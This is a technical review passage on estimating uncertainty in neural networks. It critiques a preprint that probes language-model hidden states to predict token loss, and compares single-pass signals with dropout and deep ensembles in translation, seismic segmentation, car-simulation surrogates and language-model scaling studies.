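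Testing the first view therefore requires controlling for predictive entropy. On Qwen, this lowers the correlation from 0.240 to 0.103, or about 1% of the variance left in the ranks. Carmichael requires a correlation above 0.15 under the standard controls to call a signal healthy. He classes Qwen as healthy based on its 0.255 in the main experiment, but it would fall below the threshold with entropy included. GPT-2 still has a correlation of 0.211 after the entropy control, so output probabilities don't appear to suffice for that model. But Carmichael reports this control for only three models, and the 60.3% average doesn't include it.

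For GPT-2, he tried a broader set of four controls: confidence, entropy, token frequency, and the activation vector's distance from the average one. Together they accounted for about 67% of the raw correlation. Because the four overlap, each one's share depended heavily on the order in which he added them, with entropy's ranging from 5% to 36%. The remaining third of the correlation is the part most likely to reflect something that the output doesn't show. By the theorem on loss prediction, a signal that improves on the entropy forecast indicates a fault in the output probabilities, so this remainder might also help recalibrate GPT-2.

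### A predictor trained on the last layer

Carmichael also tested whether the probe, which reads a middle layer, picks up anything that the last layer lacks. He trained a neural network with 64 hidden units to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, then controlled for its prediction as well as confidence and norm. With all three controls, the probe's correlation on Qwen 2.5 7B was about 0.13, and widening the network to 512 units made no difference.

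He interprets a positive remainder as information in the middle layers that the tested predictors can't recover from the last layer. This doesn't mean that the information is missing from the output probabilities. Predictive entropy depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, and a small network has to approximate it from the hidden vector. On Qwen, controlling for entropy alone left a remainder of 0.103, so one number computed by formula removed more than the trained network did. On GPT-2, the trained network removed more. Using both controls at once would be a stricter test.

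The GPT-2 figures for this control are also inconsistent. In the main text, they rise steadily from 0.099 for the smallest model to 0.174 for the largest, and the conclusion there is that the output layers of larger models discard more information. In an appendix table based on more runs of the probe, they are 0.140, 0.127, 0.151 and 0.084 in order of size, with no clear trend. The remaining correlation is positive in both versions, but the claim about size has little support.

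### The norm's score had to be zero

Carmichael also tested four statistics that need no training, at layer 11 of the small GPT-2, under the same controls of confidence and norm.

| Signal | Partial correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Activation norm | -0.002 |
| Sum of squared activations | -0.010 |
| Share of active entries | -0.057 |
| Entropy of the activations | -0.110 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.282 |

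These results don't show whether norms help, because the norm was one of the controls. Removing from the norm everything that the norm explains leaves nothing, so its score had to be zero whether or not it predicts the loss. The sum of squared activations is the norm squared, which ranks the tokens in the same order, so it had to score zero as well. The small values in the table can only come from rounding or from a difference in how he measured the quantities.

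A fair test would control for output confidence and predictive entropy but not for the norm. The earlier table gives only indirect evidence. Adding the norm as a control barely changed the probe's correlation on GPT-2, which suggests that the norm has little to do with whatever the probe detects there. On Pythia 410M, it raised the correlation from 0.092 to 0.107, so at a given confidence the norm must be related to the loss, the probe's score or both. Controlling for predictive entropy should remove the part of the norm's effect that passes through entropy neurons.

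Activation entropy measures how evenly a hidden vector's total activity is spread across its entries, and does not involve attention. Its score of -0.110 is not negligible. Higher activation entropy was associated with slightly lower loss, and a fitted regression could use this by giving it a negative weight. The study did not test attention entropy, so it provides no evidence for or against the second view.

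On GPT-2, the trained probe did far better than any of these formulas, as supporters of trained readouts would expect. The ten directions in which the activations vary most capture only 3.7% of the probe's direction, so a statistic such as the norm, which mainly reflects the largest variations, would miss a signal there. A probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder had 32 times as many inputs as one on the raw activations but did slightly worse, at 0.255 against 0.290.

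### Pythia, Llama and the claim about architecture

Carmichael's main finding is that the probe worked much worse on some models than on others. The table uses the standard controls, confidence and norm, and the last column adds the predictor trained on the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Partial correlation | With last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
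| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed from data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | -0.012 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | -0.002 |
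| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

In the Pythia family, all three models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, and the other six scored between 0.208 and 0.382. Size can't explain the difference, because the 1B model scored higher than both a smaller and a larger model in the low-scoring group. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either, because no layer in the low-scoring models had a normal score. The probe still found a weak signal in these models, including Pythia 1.4B, where it beat all ten probes that Carmichael trained on shuffled labels, the best of which scored 0.051.

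He concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training. He acknowledges that he can't tell from the Pythia models which part of the architecture is responsible, because the two lowest-scoring models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other model in the family has either. By an exact test, the chance that two models picked at random from the eight sizes would be the two lowest is 1 in 28. If he noticed the shared shape only after seeing the scores, that figure overstates the evidence, because almost any two models have something in common.

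In other model families, the number of layers and heads alone doesn't determine the score. GPT-2 Medium has the same width as Pythia 410M and the same number of layers (24) and heads (16), and it scored 0.290. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also match each other in layers, heads and width, but scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael therefore limits the claim to models trained in the same way and treats comparisons between families as observational. The families also differ in training data, tokenizers and many other details, any of which could explain the difference in scores.

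The evidence for a difference between families also weakened between versions of the paper. The April release, *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (2026), reported a p-value of 0.006 from a permutation test on 13 models. In the later version, the p-value is 0.053, or 0.125 without GPT-2. The April release carried a warning that its results might be incomplete or incorrect. Its title also made a stronger claim than an earlier one, which used "predicts" instead of "determines". The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the code and result files are public, and others can rerun the statistics without special hardware.

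A low score might also come from the way the probe was trained. Carmichael's probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored -0.021 on general web text when he trained it on that kind of text, but 0.190 when he trained it on Wikipedia. A useful linear direction therefore existed, but training on web text failed to find it. The same happened with several other models. He suspects that the messier text makes the labels too noisy.

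The amount of data used to train the probe also matters. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the score stayed at about 0.15 until the training set reached between 403,000 and 538,000 tokens, then rose to 0.215. The low scores varied little between runs, so they looked reliable. Carmichael states that the low-scoring models remained low at budgets well above this kind of threshold. At his standard budget, though, the probe for Pythia 410M would get only about 358,000 tokens. The larger low-scoring models had more, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain their scores.

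Nonlinear probes narrowed the gap but did not close it. On a separate test set, one nonlinear probe raised Pythia 1.4B's score from 0.129 to 0.172, and another raised Llama 3.2 3B's score at its last layer from 0.104 to 0.147. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.191 with a linear probe. The split between healthy and collapsed models is therefore less clear than it appears from the Pythia scores alone.

### When the signal fades during training

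Carmichael tracked the signal through training using public copies of the Pythia models saved at different stages. He compared the 1B and 1.4B models, whose hidden vectors have the same number of entries.

| Training tokens so far | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16.8 billion | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 33.6 billion | 0.134 | 0.123 |
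| 67.1 billion | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 134.2 billion | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 268.4 billion | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 299.9 billion | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models had a clear signal at the start and lost much of it by 33.6 billion tokens. The 1B model recovered, but the 1.4B model did so only briefly, at 134.2 billion tokens. Its score there, 0.214, was higher than the final score of Pythia 2.8B, and the model would have counted as healthy if training had stopped at that point. The scores clearly fluctuate from stage to stage, and the paper's small error ranges only cover differences between probes trained on the same copy of a model.

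Carmichael describes the decline as erasure, since the information was available early in training but not later. The first view suggests another explanation, because an internal signal adds to the output only when the output leaves something out. At the first stage, both models predicted very poorly, with average losses above 7, and their output probabilities probably left out much of the information in their hidden states. As training continued, the 1.4B model may have learned to put that information into its output. Its final average loss was 2.91, slightly lower than the 1B model's 3.03.

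The last-layer control can't distinguish these explanations, because the remainder would shrink to zero either way. One way to tell them apart is to compare how well each model's predictive entropy forecasts its loss. If the entropy forecast became more accurate in the 1.4B model as the probe's advantage disappeared, the information had moved into the output; otherwise, "erasure" would be the better word. The two cases call for opposite decisions about which model to deploy, so a low partial correlation by itself is no reason to avoid a model.

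### How many extra errors the probe catches

Carmichael measured the probe's practical value by counting exclusive catches, the errors that the probe flags and output confidence doesn't. He defined an error as a token whose loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors. On GPT-2, with each monitor flagging 20% of tokens, the probe's exclusive catches were 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random would give 13.0%.

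If 500 of 1,000 tokens are errors, the random figure implies that confidence catches about 175 of them with 200 flags, leaving 325. Flagging 200 tokens at random would catch a fifth of those, or 65, while the probe catches about 75, or ten more. At a flag rate of 10%, the probe catches missed errors amounting to 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for random flagging, a gain of 13 or 14 errors from 100 flags.

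Random flags do well on this measure because it favors monitors that differ from confidence. An exact copy of the confidence score would have no exclusive catches, however good it was. Random flags also have a minimum expected score. At a 20% flag rate, confidence can catch at most 200 of the 500 errors, and random flags catch on average at least 60 of the 300 or more that remain, or 12% of all errors. The table compares some of Carmichael's results with this minimum, calculated for each flag rate.

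| Model | 5% flagged | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Minimum for random flags | 4.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Carmichael notes that the models converge to between 12% and 15% at a 20% flag rate, and attributes this to a ceiling set by the structure of the errors. Random flags would achieve much of that 12% to 15%. The probe's advantage is clearest at low flag rates on models with a strong signal, such as Mistral, though even there the true figure for random flags may be somewhat above the minimum.

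An operator could also use the extra flags on the tokens with the next-lowest confidence. In the GPT-2 example, about 95 of the 100 tokens with the lowest confidence are errors, as are about 80 of the next 100. Flagging a third 100 might well catch more errors than using the probe would. Carmichael reports that confidence was more precise than the probe at every flag rate he tested.

He then applied the Wikipedia-trained probes, without further training, to three instruction-tuned models answering questions from reading-comprehension, medical and general-knowledge tests. At a 20% flag rate, exclusive catches were between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and 6.6% and 4.1% in the other two. The highest figure came from Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions, about 40% of which it got wrong. At that error rate, exclusive catches from random flags would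 be between 10% and 16% of errors, depending on how many errors confidence catches, so the 13.4% may be no better than chance. Carmichael didn't compute random baselines for these tests, and claims only that the probe's catches don't overlap with those of confidence. In the abstract, he describes the result as about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses, but the tables give percentages of all errors.

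The probe was of little use for detecting confident wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its AUROC among these answers was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for the three models. Supporters of ensembles expect this kind of failure from any single network, although the members of an ensemble can also share a misconception.

### More about the decision, or more about the answer?

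A signal that predicts token loss may be useless for predicting whether a whole answer is correct, so whole answers need a separate test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares two kinds of confidence in four models on factual questions with four options each. One is the output probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, and the other is the verbal confidence that the model outputs in a separate run.

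For GPT-4o, the output probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, which leaves limited room for any other signal to help. It was also the best predictor of whether the model would decline a question when allowed to, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or of the question's wording and topic. Adding stated confidence improved this prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right from wrong answers. The study also decoded the hidden state just before the answer, and concludes from these experiments that output probability and stated confidence are both incomplete readouts of a richer internal representation.

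That conclusion does not necessarily favour trained readouts, because a hidden state can contain more information about what a model will do without containing more about whether it is right. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. Withholding the same number of answers by output probability, with an AUROC of 0.90, should have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%, if the scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance.

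The steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B support the same conclusion. Steering greatly changed how often the model declined to answer, but the answers it still gave under the strongest steering towards low confidence were not much more accurate than those it gave under the strongest steering towards high confidence (59.2% correct against 53.7%). This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that the same model's stated confidence was no better than its token probabilities at detecting errors.

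Many probe studies don't compare their probes with output confidence. Carmichael names two from 2025, Zhang and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* and Afzal and colleagues' *Knowing Before Saying*. Both report how well probes predict correct answers or successful reasoning, but neither controls for output confidence, so we can't tell from their scores how much the hidden states add to it.

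Eusebi et al. and Tan et al. did make the comparison for whole answers. In both studies, the internal signals helped where the output probabilities were poor, as the theorem on loss prediction would suggest.

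## Can one forward pass replace an ensemble?

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members usually gives a lower loss than using one member's prediction, and the differences between the predictions measure model uncertainty. A proxy computed in one forward pass might replace either benefit, so a good comparison has to show which one makes the ensemble's uncertainty score useful. The most informative studies evaluate several signals on the same predictions.

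### Six language pairs, one set of ratings

Fomicheva and colleagues made a broad comparison of this kind, using human ratings of machine translations as the target. They trained a transformer for each of six language pairs, using 564,000 to 23.7 million sentence pairs, and tested every signal on 1,000 translated Wikipedia sentences per language pair.

They estimated model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Each network scored its own finished translation 30 times, each time with neurons switched off at random with probability 0.3. Let $s_n$ be the average log-probability of the translation's tokens on pass $n$. The dropout mean is the average of the 30 values of $s_n$, and the dropout variance is their variance. They also had the networks write new translations with dropout on, and measured how similar these were to one another.

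The table shows Pearson correlations with the ratings. A positive number means that the signal pointed the right way.

| Signal | Sinhala to English | Nepali to English | Estonian to English | Romanian to English | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Variation of log-probability between tokens | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
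| Predictive entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Attention entropy, average of all heads | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Attention entropy, best head | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.168 |
| Dropout mean | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |

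The dropout mean did better than predictive entropy on all six language pairs. On its own, the dropout variance from the same 30 passes did worse than predictive entropy on five pairs and worse than the plain average log-probability on all six. Repeated passes therefore helped mainly when they were averaged.

The variance doesn't measure how probable the translation was. Suppose one translation has an average log-probability of -2.0 on every pass, and another has -0.3 on half the passes and -0.7 on the rest. The variances are 0 and 0.04, so the first translation looks more certain, although the network gave its words much lower probabilities.

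The dropout mean partly reflects disagreement between passes, because it averages log probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 on every pass contributes -0.69. A token with 0.9 on half the passes and 0.1 on the others has the same average probability but contributes -1.20. Fomicheva and colleagues did not test the logarithm of the average probability, which would have separated the effect of the average probability from that of disagreement.

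Attention entropy averaged over all heads was worse than predictive entropy on every language pair. The best head beat predictive entropy for Romanian and German, but finding that head requires human ratings. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that words in different languages often don't correspond one to one, so widely spread attention doesn't necessarily mean a bad translation.

The first three signals in the table need only one run of the network, and the best of them comes within 0.05 of the dropout mean on every language pair except Estonian to English, where the dropout mean leads by 0.156. But the best signal varies by pair, and a user without ratings wouldn't know which to choose.

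Dropout passes share one set of trained weights, so these results may not apply to a true ensemble. Fomicheva and colleagues ran a smaller test with four separately trained Estonian-to-English networks. They translated 400 sentences by averaging the networks' output probabilities, and had the translations rated. The ensemble's average log-probability correlated with the ratings at 0.538, against 0.482 for a single network and 0.526 for the dropout mean. With 400 sentences, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the test is too small to show whether the ensemble differs from dropout.

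Each system in this test also produced its own translations, and their quality affects the correlation. When a single network chose its words by random sampling, its correlation rose to 0.533, while the average rating of its translations fell from 59 to 42. The ensemble's translations had the highest average rating, 61, but its score was again an average, not a measure of disagreement.

### Thirty networks against one on seismic images

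*RADMI* (Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) compared a single-pass proxy with an ensemble of 30 networks. The task was segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The images were vertical sections of the rock under the North Sea, and the labels were six rock types.

A segmentation network first compresses the image and then rebuilds it in a series of decoder layers with increasing resolution. RADMI measures how strongly the activations of one decoder layer depend on those of the next, within a small patch around each pixel. Stevens and colleagues treat the two sets of activations as jointly normal, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ and a joint covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mutual information between the layers is then

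$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}{|\Sigma|}$$

With one channel in each layer, this reduces to $-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51. Stevens and colleagues expect high values at the boundaries between rock types, where the decoder has to combine conflicting information from both sides. (The mutual information used for ensembles measures the disagreement between networks, which is a different quantity.)

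The signals were tested on 200 sections. One method in the table, prediction switches, counts how often a pixel's predicted label changed between successive stages of training.

| Signal | Passes | Pearson correlation with error | Spearman correlation with error | Pearson correlation with the ensemble's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 30 | 0.715 | 0.568 | – |
| RADMI | 1 | 0.543 | 0.496 | 0.674 |
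| Predictive entropy | 1 | 0.493 | 0.291 | 0.605 |
| One minus output confidence | 1 | 0.467 | 0.297 | 0.571 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 | 0.467 | 0.382 | 0.639 |
| Prediction switches | 300 | 0.462 | 0.437 | 0.627 |

RADMI closed less than a quarter of the gap between predictive entropy and the ensemble in Pearson correlation, but about three quarters in Spearman correlation. It thus ranked the pixels fairly well over the whole image but was less successful at picking out the worst ones. The scores for overlap between flagged pixels and actual errors support this interpretation, at 0.378 for the ensemble, 0.234 for RADMI and 0.207 for predictive entropy.

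The ensemble's score here was the entropy of the 30 networks' averaged prediction, which includes both data uncertainty and disagreement. The ensemble's advantage may therefore come largely from better averaged probabilities, as in the translation study. Segmentation errors tend to lie near boundaries, but Stevens and colleagues did not compare RADMI with a map of the distance to the nearest predicted boundary, which would also take one pass.

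The main test was how closely each signal matched the ensemble's score. Dropout matched it better than predictive entropy did, but was slightly worse at locating errors, as measured by Pearson correlation. Judging a proxy only by its match to the ensemble is therefore risky, and it also has to be checked against the errors themselves.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Other single-pass methods compare a new input's hidden vector with those of the training examples, and assign high model uncertainty to vectors far from all of them. In the fruit example, a red but hard fruit ought to be far from both the ripe and the unripe training fruit. But a network that learned to classify by colour might discard information about softness. The hard red fruit's hidden vector would then be close to those of the ripe fruit, and the method would wrongly assign it low model uncertainty. These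 methods therefore need a network whose hidden vectors preserve the relevant differences between inputs.

A common way to turn distance into uncertainty is to replace the network's last layer with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts a value at a new point from its similarity to reference points, and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, use a similarity that depends on the scaled distance $r$:

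$$k(r) = \Big(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac53 r^2\Big)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}$$

With a single reference point whose value is known exactly, the variance at distance $r$ from that point is $1-k(r)^2$ times its maximum. The variance is 6% of the maximum at a distance of 0.2, 73% at 1 and almost 100% at 3.

Tangsali and colleagues compared this method with dropout and an ensemble of five. Their networks were surrogates for slow physical simulations and predicted the air pressure and friction at each point of a car's surface from its shape. They trained the networks on 3,252 cars with sloping rear ends and tested them on 100 others of the same type. The table shows how often the true value fell inside the stated 95% interval, before and after they rescaled the intervals using another 100 cars. It also shows the Spearman correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error at each point.

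| Method | Passes | Coverage, original | Coverage, rescaled | Correlation with local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total variance | 1 | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0.726 |
| Gaussian process, distance part only | 1 | – | – | 0.612 |
| Dropout | 20 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 0.561 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 68.1% | 95.4% | 0.549 |

The single-pass method had the best intervals before rescaling and the highest correlation. But most of its variance came from a small network in the output layer that learned the typical size of the remaining errors. The standard deviation from distance was only about a tenth of the total. The small network's output serves much the same purpose as a trained loss predictor. The ensemble had no such output, although every member has one in the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

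The distance part alone still correlated more strongly with the errors than ensemble disagreement did. But the ensemble had only five members, so its standard deviation at each point is a rough estimate, with a sampling error of about 35% under ideal conditions. That noise would lower the ensemble's correlation, so a larger ensemble might have done better.

The ranking changed when the surrogates predicted how car bodies deform in a crash. Dropout, now with 32 passes, correlated at 0.347 with the local errors. The Gaussian process's total variance correlated at 0.207, and the distance part at -0.103, so greater distance went with slightly smaller errors. The test covered only seven car designs and included no ensemble. The Gaussian process also made worse predictions.

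Separate networks also capture how errors at different points move together, which a list of variances does not. This matters because an engineer usually wants the uncertainty of the car's total drag, which is a sum over the whole surface. If 100 points each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they all move together. Each ensemble member predicts the complete surface, so the drag can be computed for every member and the spread measured. The ensemble's standard deviations for drag were 15 to 22 times as large as those from treating the points as independent, while dropout's differed by only about 10%. The Gaussian process in this study produced a separate variance for each point, with no information on how the errors move together. Tangsali and colleagues found no method whose drag uncertainty reliably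 ranked the errors in drag, so the ensemble's larger spread does not by itself identify the worst cases.

Calibration is another weak point of single-pass methods. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of them and found that they recognised unfamiliar inputs well with almost no extra computation, and worked on realistic image tasks. But their uncertainty was poorly calibrated when the inputs changed gradually. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembles still give the best uncertainty estimates, and that well-designed single-pass methods recover much of that quality. Single-pass methods miss the difference between separate solutions that fit the training data, such as the colour rule and the softness rule. A small ensemble of distance-based networks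 could be a compromise, but the survey treats its value as an open question.

### One larger network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. They measure a prediction's uncertainty by $U(p) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$,

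$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_i \text{Var}_m(p_{m,i})}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

When two networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the networks' average uncertainty is 0.18, their disagreement is 0.32 and the total uncertainty is 0.50.

If disagreement reveals gaps in the training data, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when the members are individually just as uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 ensembles, each made up of five image classifiers. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images, but so was the individual members' uncertainty. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same in the familiar and unfamiliar sets. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating disagreement as a measure of model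 uncertainty alone, and the members' own uncertainty as a measure of data uncertainty alone.

This result is limited evidence against ensembles. The experiment compares two sets of images and doesn't test whether, within one set, images with more disagreement are misclassified more often. Computing the average member uncertainty also takes five networks, so the experiment doesn't show that one ordinary network would be enough.

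Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had the same Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities, summed over the classes) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81. By the ambiguity decomposition, disagreement equals the average improvement from ensembling, so the images with high disagreement seem to be those on which a larger network would also do better.

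Two improvements over the same baseline are bound to be correlated. Even if the three scores were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5. But in control comparisons, Abe and colleagues found that the improvements were about as similar as those from two matched ensembles. They also found that ensembles did no better on unfamiliar images than single networks that performed equally well on familiar ones.

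They still consider ensembles useful, because ensembling reliably improves an existing network, whereas training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult. They also expect their results to depend on using very large networks that fit the training data perfectly. A larger network's predictions may match the ensemble's average without showing where the ensemble's members disagree. Kirsch found that the predictions of different random forests came to agree as he added more trees to each, the same loss of disagreement he found in groups of networks.

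*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for graph data, such as linked documents or people, end up with different weights but compute nearly the same function. A single forward pass is then almost as informative as the ensemble, because the ensemble's members disagree too little to add much.

### A reply from language models

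Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, dispute that a larger network will always be the better choice. Let $E$ be the loss that no model can avoid because texts can continue in several ways. The avoidable loss of an average ensemble member then has two parts:

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{errors the members share}}$$

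Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's loss. The spread measures the members' disagreement and equals the reduction in loss from ensembling, $\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}$. Comparing the members cannot reveal errors they all share, including those that arise because the models are too small.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts of the avoidable loss, the disagreement between models and the errors they share, in 72 comparisons of public language models and in a family of small models they trained themselves. Both parts shrank as models grew, but disagreement shrank more slowly. In one family, disagreement fell in proportion to $N^{-0.162}$ and shared errors in proportion to $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With ten times as many parameters, disagreement falls by 31% and shared errors by 42%. If disagreement accounted for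 10% of the avoidable loss in the smaller models, it would account for about 12% in the larger ones.

The trend is slow, and the size of the visible share depends on $E$, which nobody knows exactly. But if the trend continues, two models above a certain size will have a lower loss than one model with twice the parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a formula for this size that raises a ratio of fitted constants to the power $1/(\alpha-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent for the loss and $\gamma$ the exponent for the spread. In the same family this power is about 11, so a 10% error in the ratio would change the predicted size almost threefold. In their measurements, the gap between ensembles and larger models generally narrowed with size, but most ensembles still had the higher loss. They cite work by Kim and colleagues in which ensembles beat larger language models that had to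 reuse the same training data many times.

A comparison of disagreement with single-pass signals is more relevant to uncertainty. It tested how well each signal ranked contexts by the gap between a model's prediction and that of a much larger reference model, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for smaller Qwen models. At the larger model sizes, disagreement did this better than predictive entropy or a linear probe on the hidden states.

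This target favours disagreement over entropy. When a text could continue in many ways and both models assign those continuations the right probabilities, entropy is high but the gap is zero, so the target doesn't reward entropy for predicting the high loss. The result is therefore good evidence that several models reveal missing knowledge better than one pass does. It is weaker evidence about which signal a user should choose to avoid wrong answers, because those can come from either missing knowledge or text that could continue in many ways.

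### Teaching one network what several would show

Once the networks in an ensemble are trained, their disagreement on an input depends only on that input, so another network could in principle learn to compute it in one pass. Ensemble distillation applies this idea by training a single student network on the ensemble's outputs.

A student network that learns only the ensemble's average prediction can replace that average but not the measure of disagreement among the members. Predicting disagreement requires a second output trained on the mutual information. This training doesn't need correct answers, but it does need inputs on which the members disagree. Ordinary training examples are a poor source of such inputs because all the members have learned to fit them.

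Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply a similar idea to repeated sampling. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 nats. The probe is a linear readout trained to predict from the hidden state whether this entropy is high, so the user no longer has to draw the samples. Even a perfect probe would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the semantic entropy would be zero.

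Ahdritz and colleagues, also in 2024, used a larger model as the teacher, training readouts on a small model's hidden states to predict whether the larger model would be certain about the next token. If the small model is uncertain where the larger one would not be, the small model probably lacks knowledge. The linear probe in the recent comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues follows this approach. Disagreement outperformed the probe at larger sizes, which suggests that one hidden state does not easily yield all the information a second network would provide.

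Tan and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a linear map that estimates a base model's confidence from the tuned model's hidden states. On MMLU, running the base model itself improved on temperature scaling, and the map achieved about 95% of that improvement. But a base model and its tuned version share most of their training, so the hidden states of one probably contain much of the information needed to predict the other's output. This may not be true of two networks trained separately.

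### Training runs, passes and labels

The table compares the costs. It leaves out the data for training the original network.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per input | Additional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, average attention entropy or RADMI | 1 | 1 | None |
| Attention entropy of the best head | 1 | 1 | Rated outputs, to choose the head |
| Linear probe for correctness | 1 | 1 | Answers marked right or wrong |
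| Gaussian process output layer | 1 | 1 | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | 1 | Several sampled answers to each training question |
| Distilled disagreement | An ensemble and a student | 1 | The ensemble's outputs on many inputs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 to 30 | None |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 30 | 5 to 30 | None |

Methods that can rank predictions by uncertainty without labels may still need labels to calibrate their estimates. In the car study, the ensemble's intervals had to be widened about threefold to reach their stated coverage, dropout's about fourfold, and the Gaussian process's by 19% to 40%. Labels don't always improve the ranking much. Fomicheva and colleagues compared their signals with a quality predictor trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair. The dropout mean, which used no ratings, came within 0.02 of the predictor's correlation on four of the six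 pairs.

Passes also differ in how much computation they take. Computing the dropout mean only requires scoring an existing translation, whereas measuring the similarity of dropout translations requires generating new ones. One pass through a network with four times the parameters takes about as much computation as four passes through the small one. If the larger network has twice the parameters and trains on twice the data, it takes as much computation to train as four small networks but half as much to run. The single large network of Abe and colleagues saves computation only in cases like this one.

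Distillation moves the extra computation from use to training. If an engineer samples ten answers to each of 10,000 questions to train a semantic entropy probe, training requires 100,000 sampled answers. Each later question then needs one answer instead of ten, so the savings offset the training samples after about 11,000 questions.

Sharing part of the training among an ensemble's members saves computation but reduces the spread between them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models together for the first part of training, then separately on the remaining data in different orders. When the shared part was a fraction $b/T$ of the whole, the models lost a fraction of about $0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$ of the spread. Five networks that share the first half of training need the computation of three full training runs instead of five, but lose about 63% of the spread. When the researchers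 branched off adapters instead of full networks from a late stage of training, the spread was two to four times smaller still.

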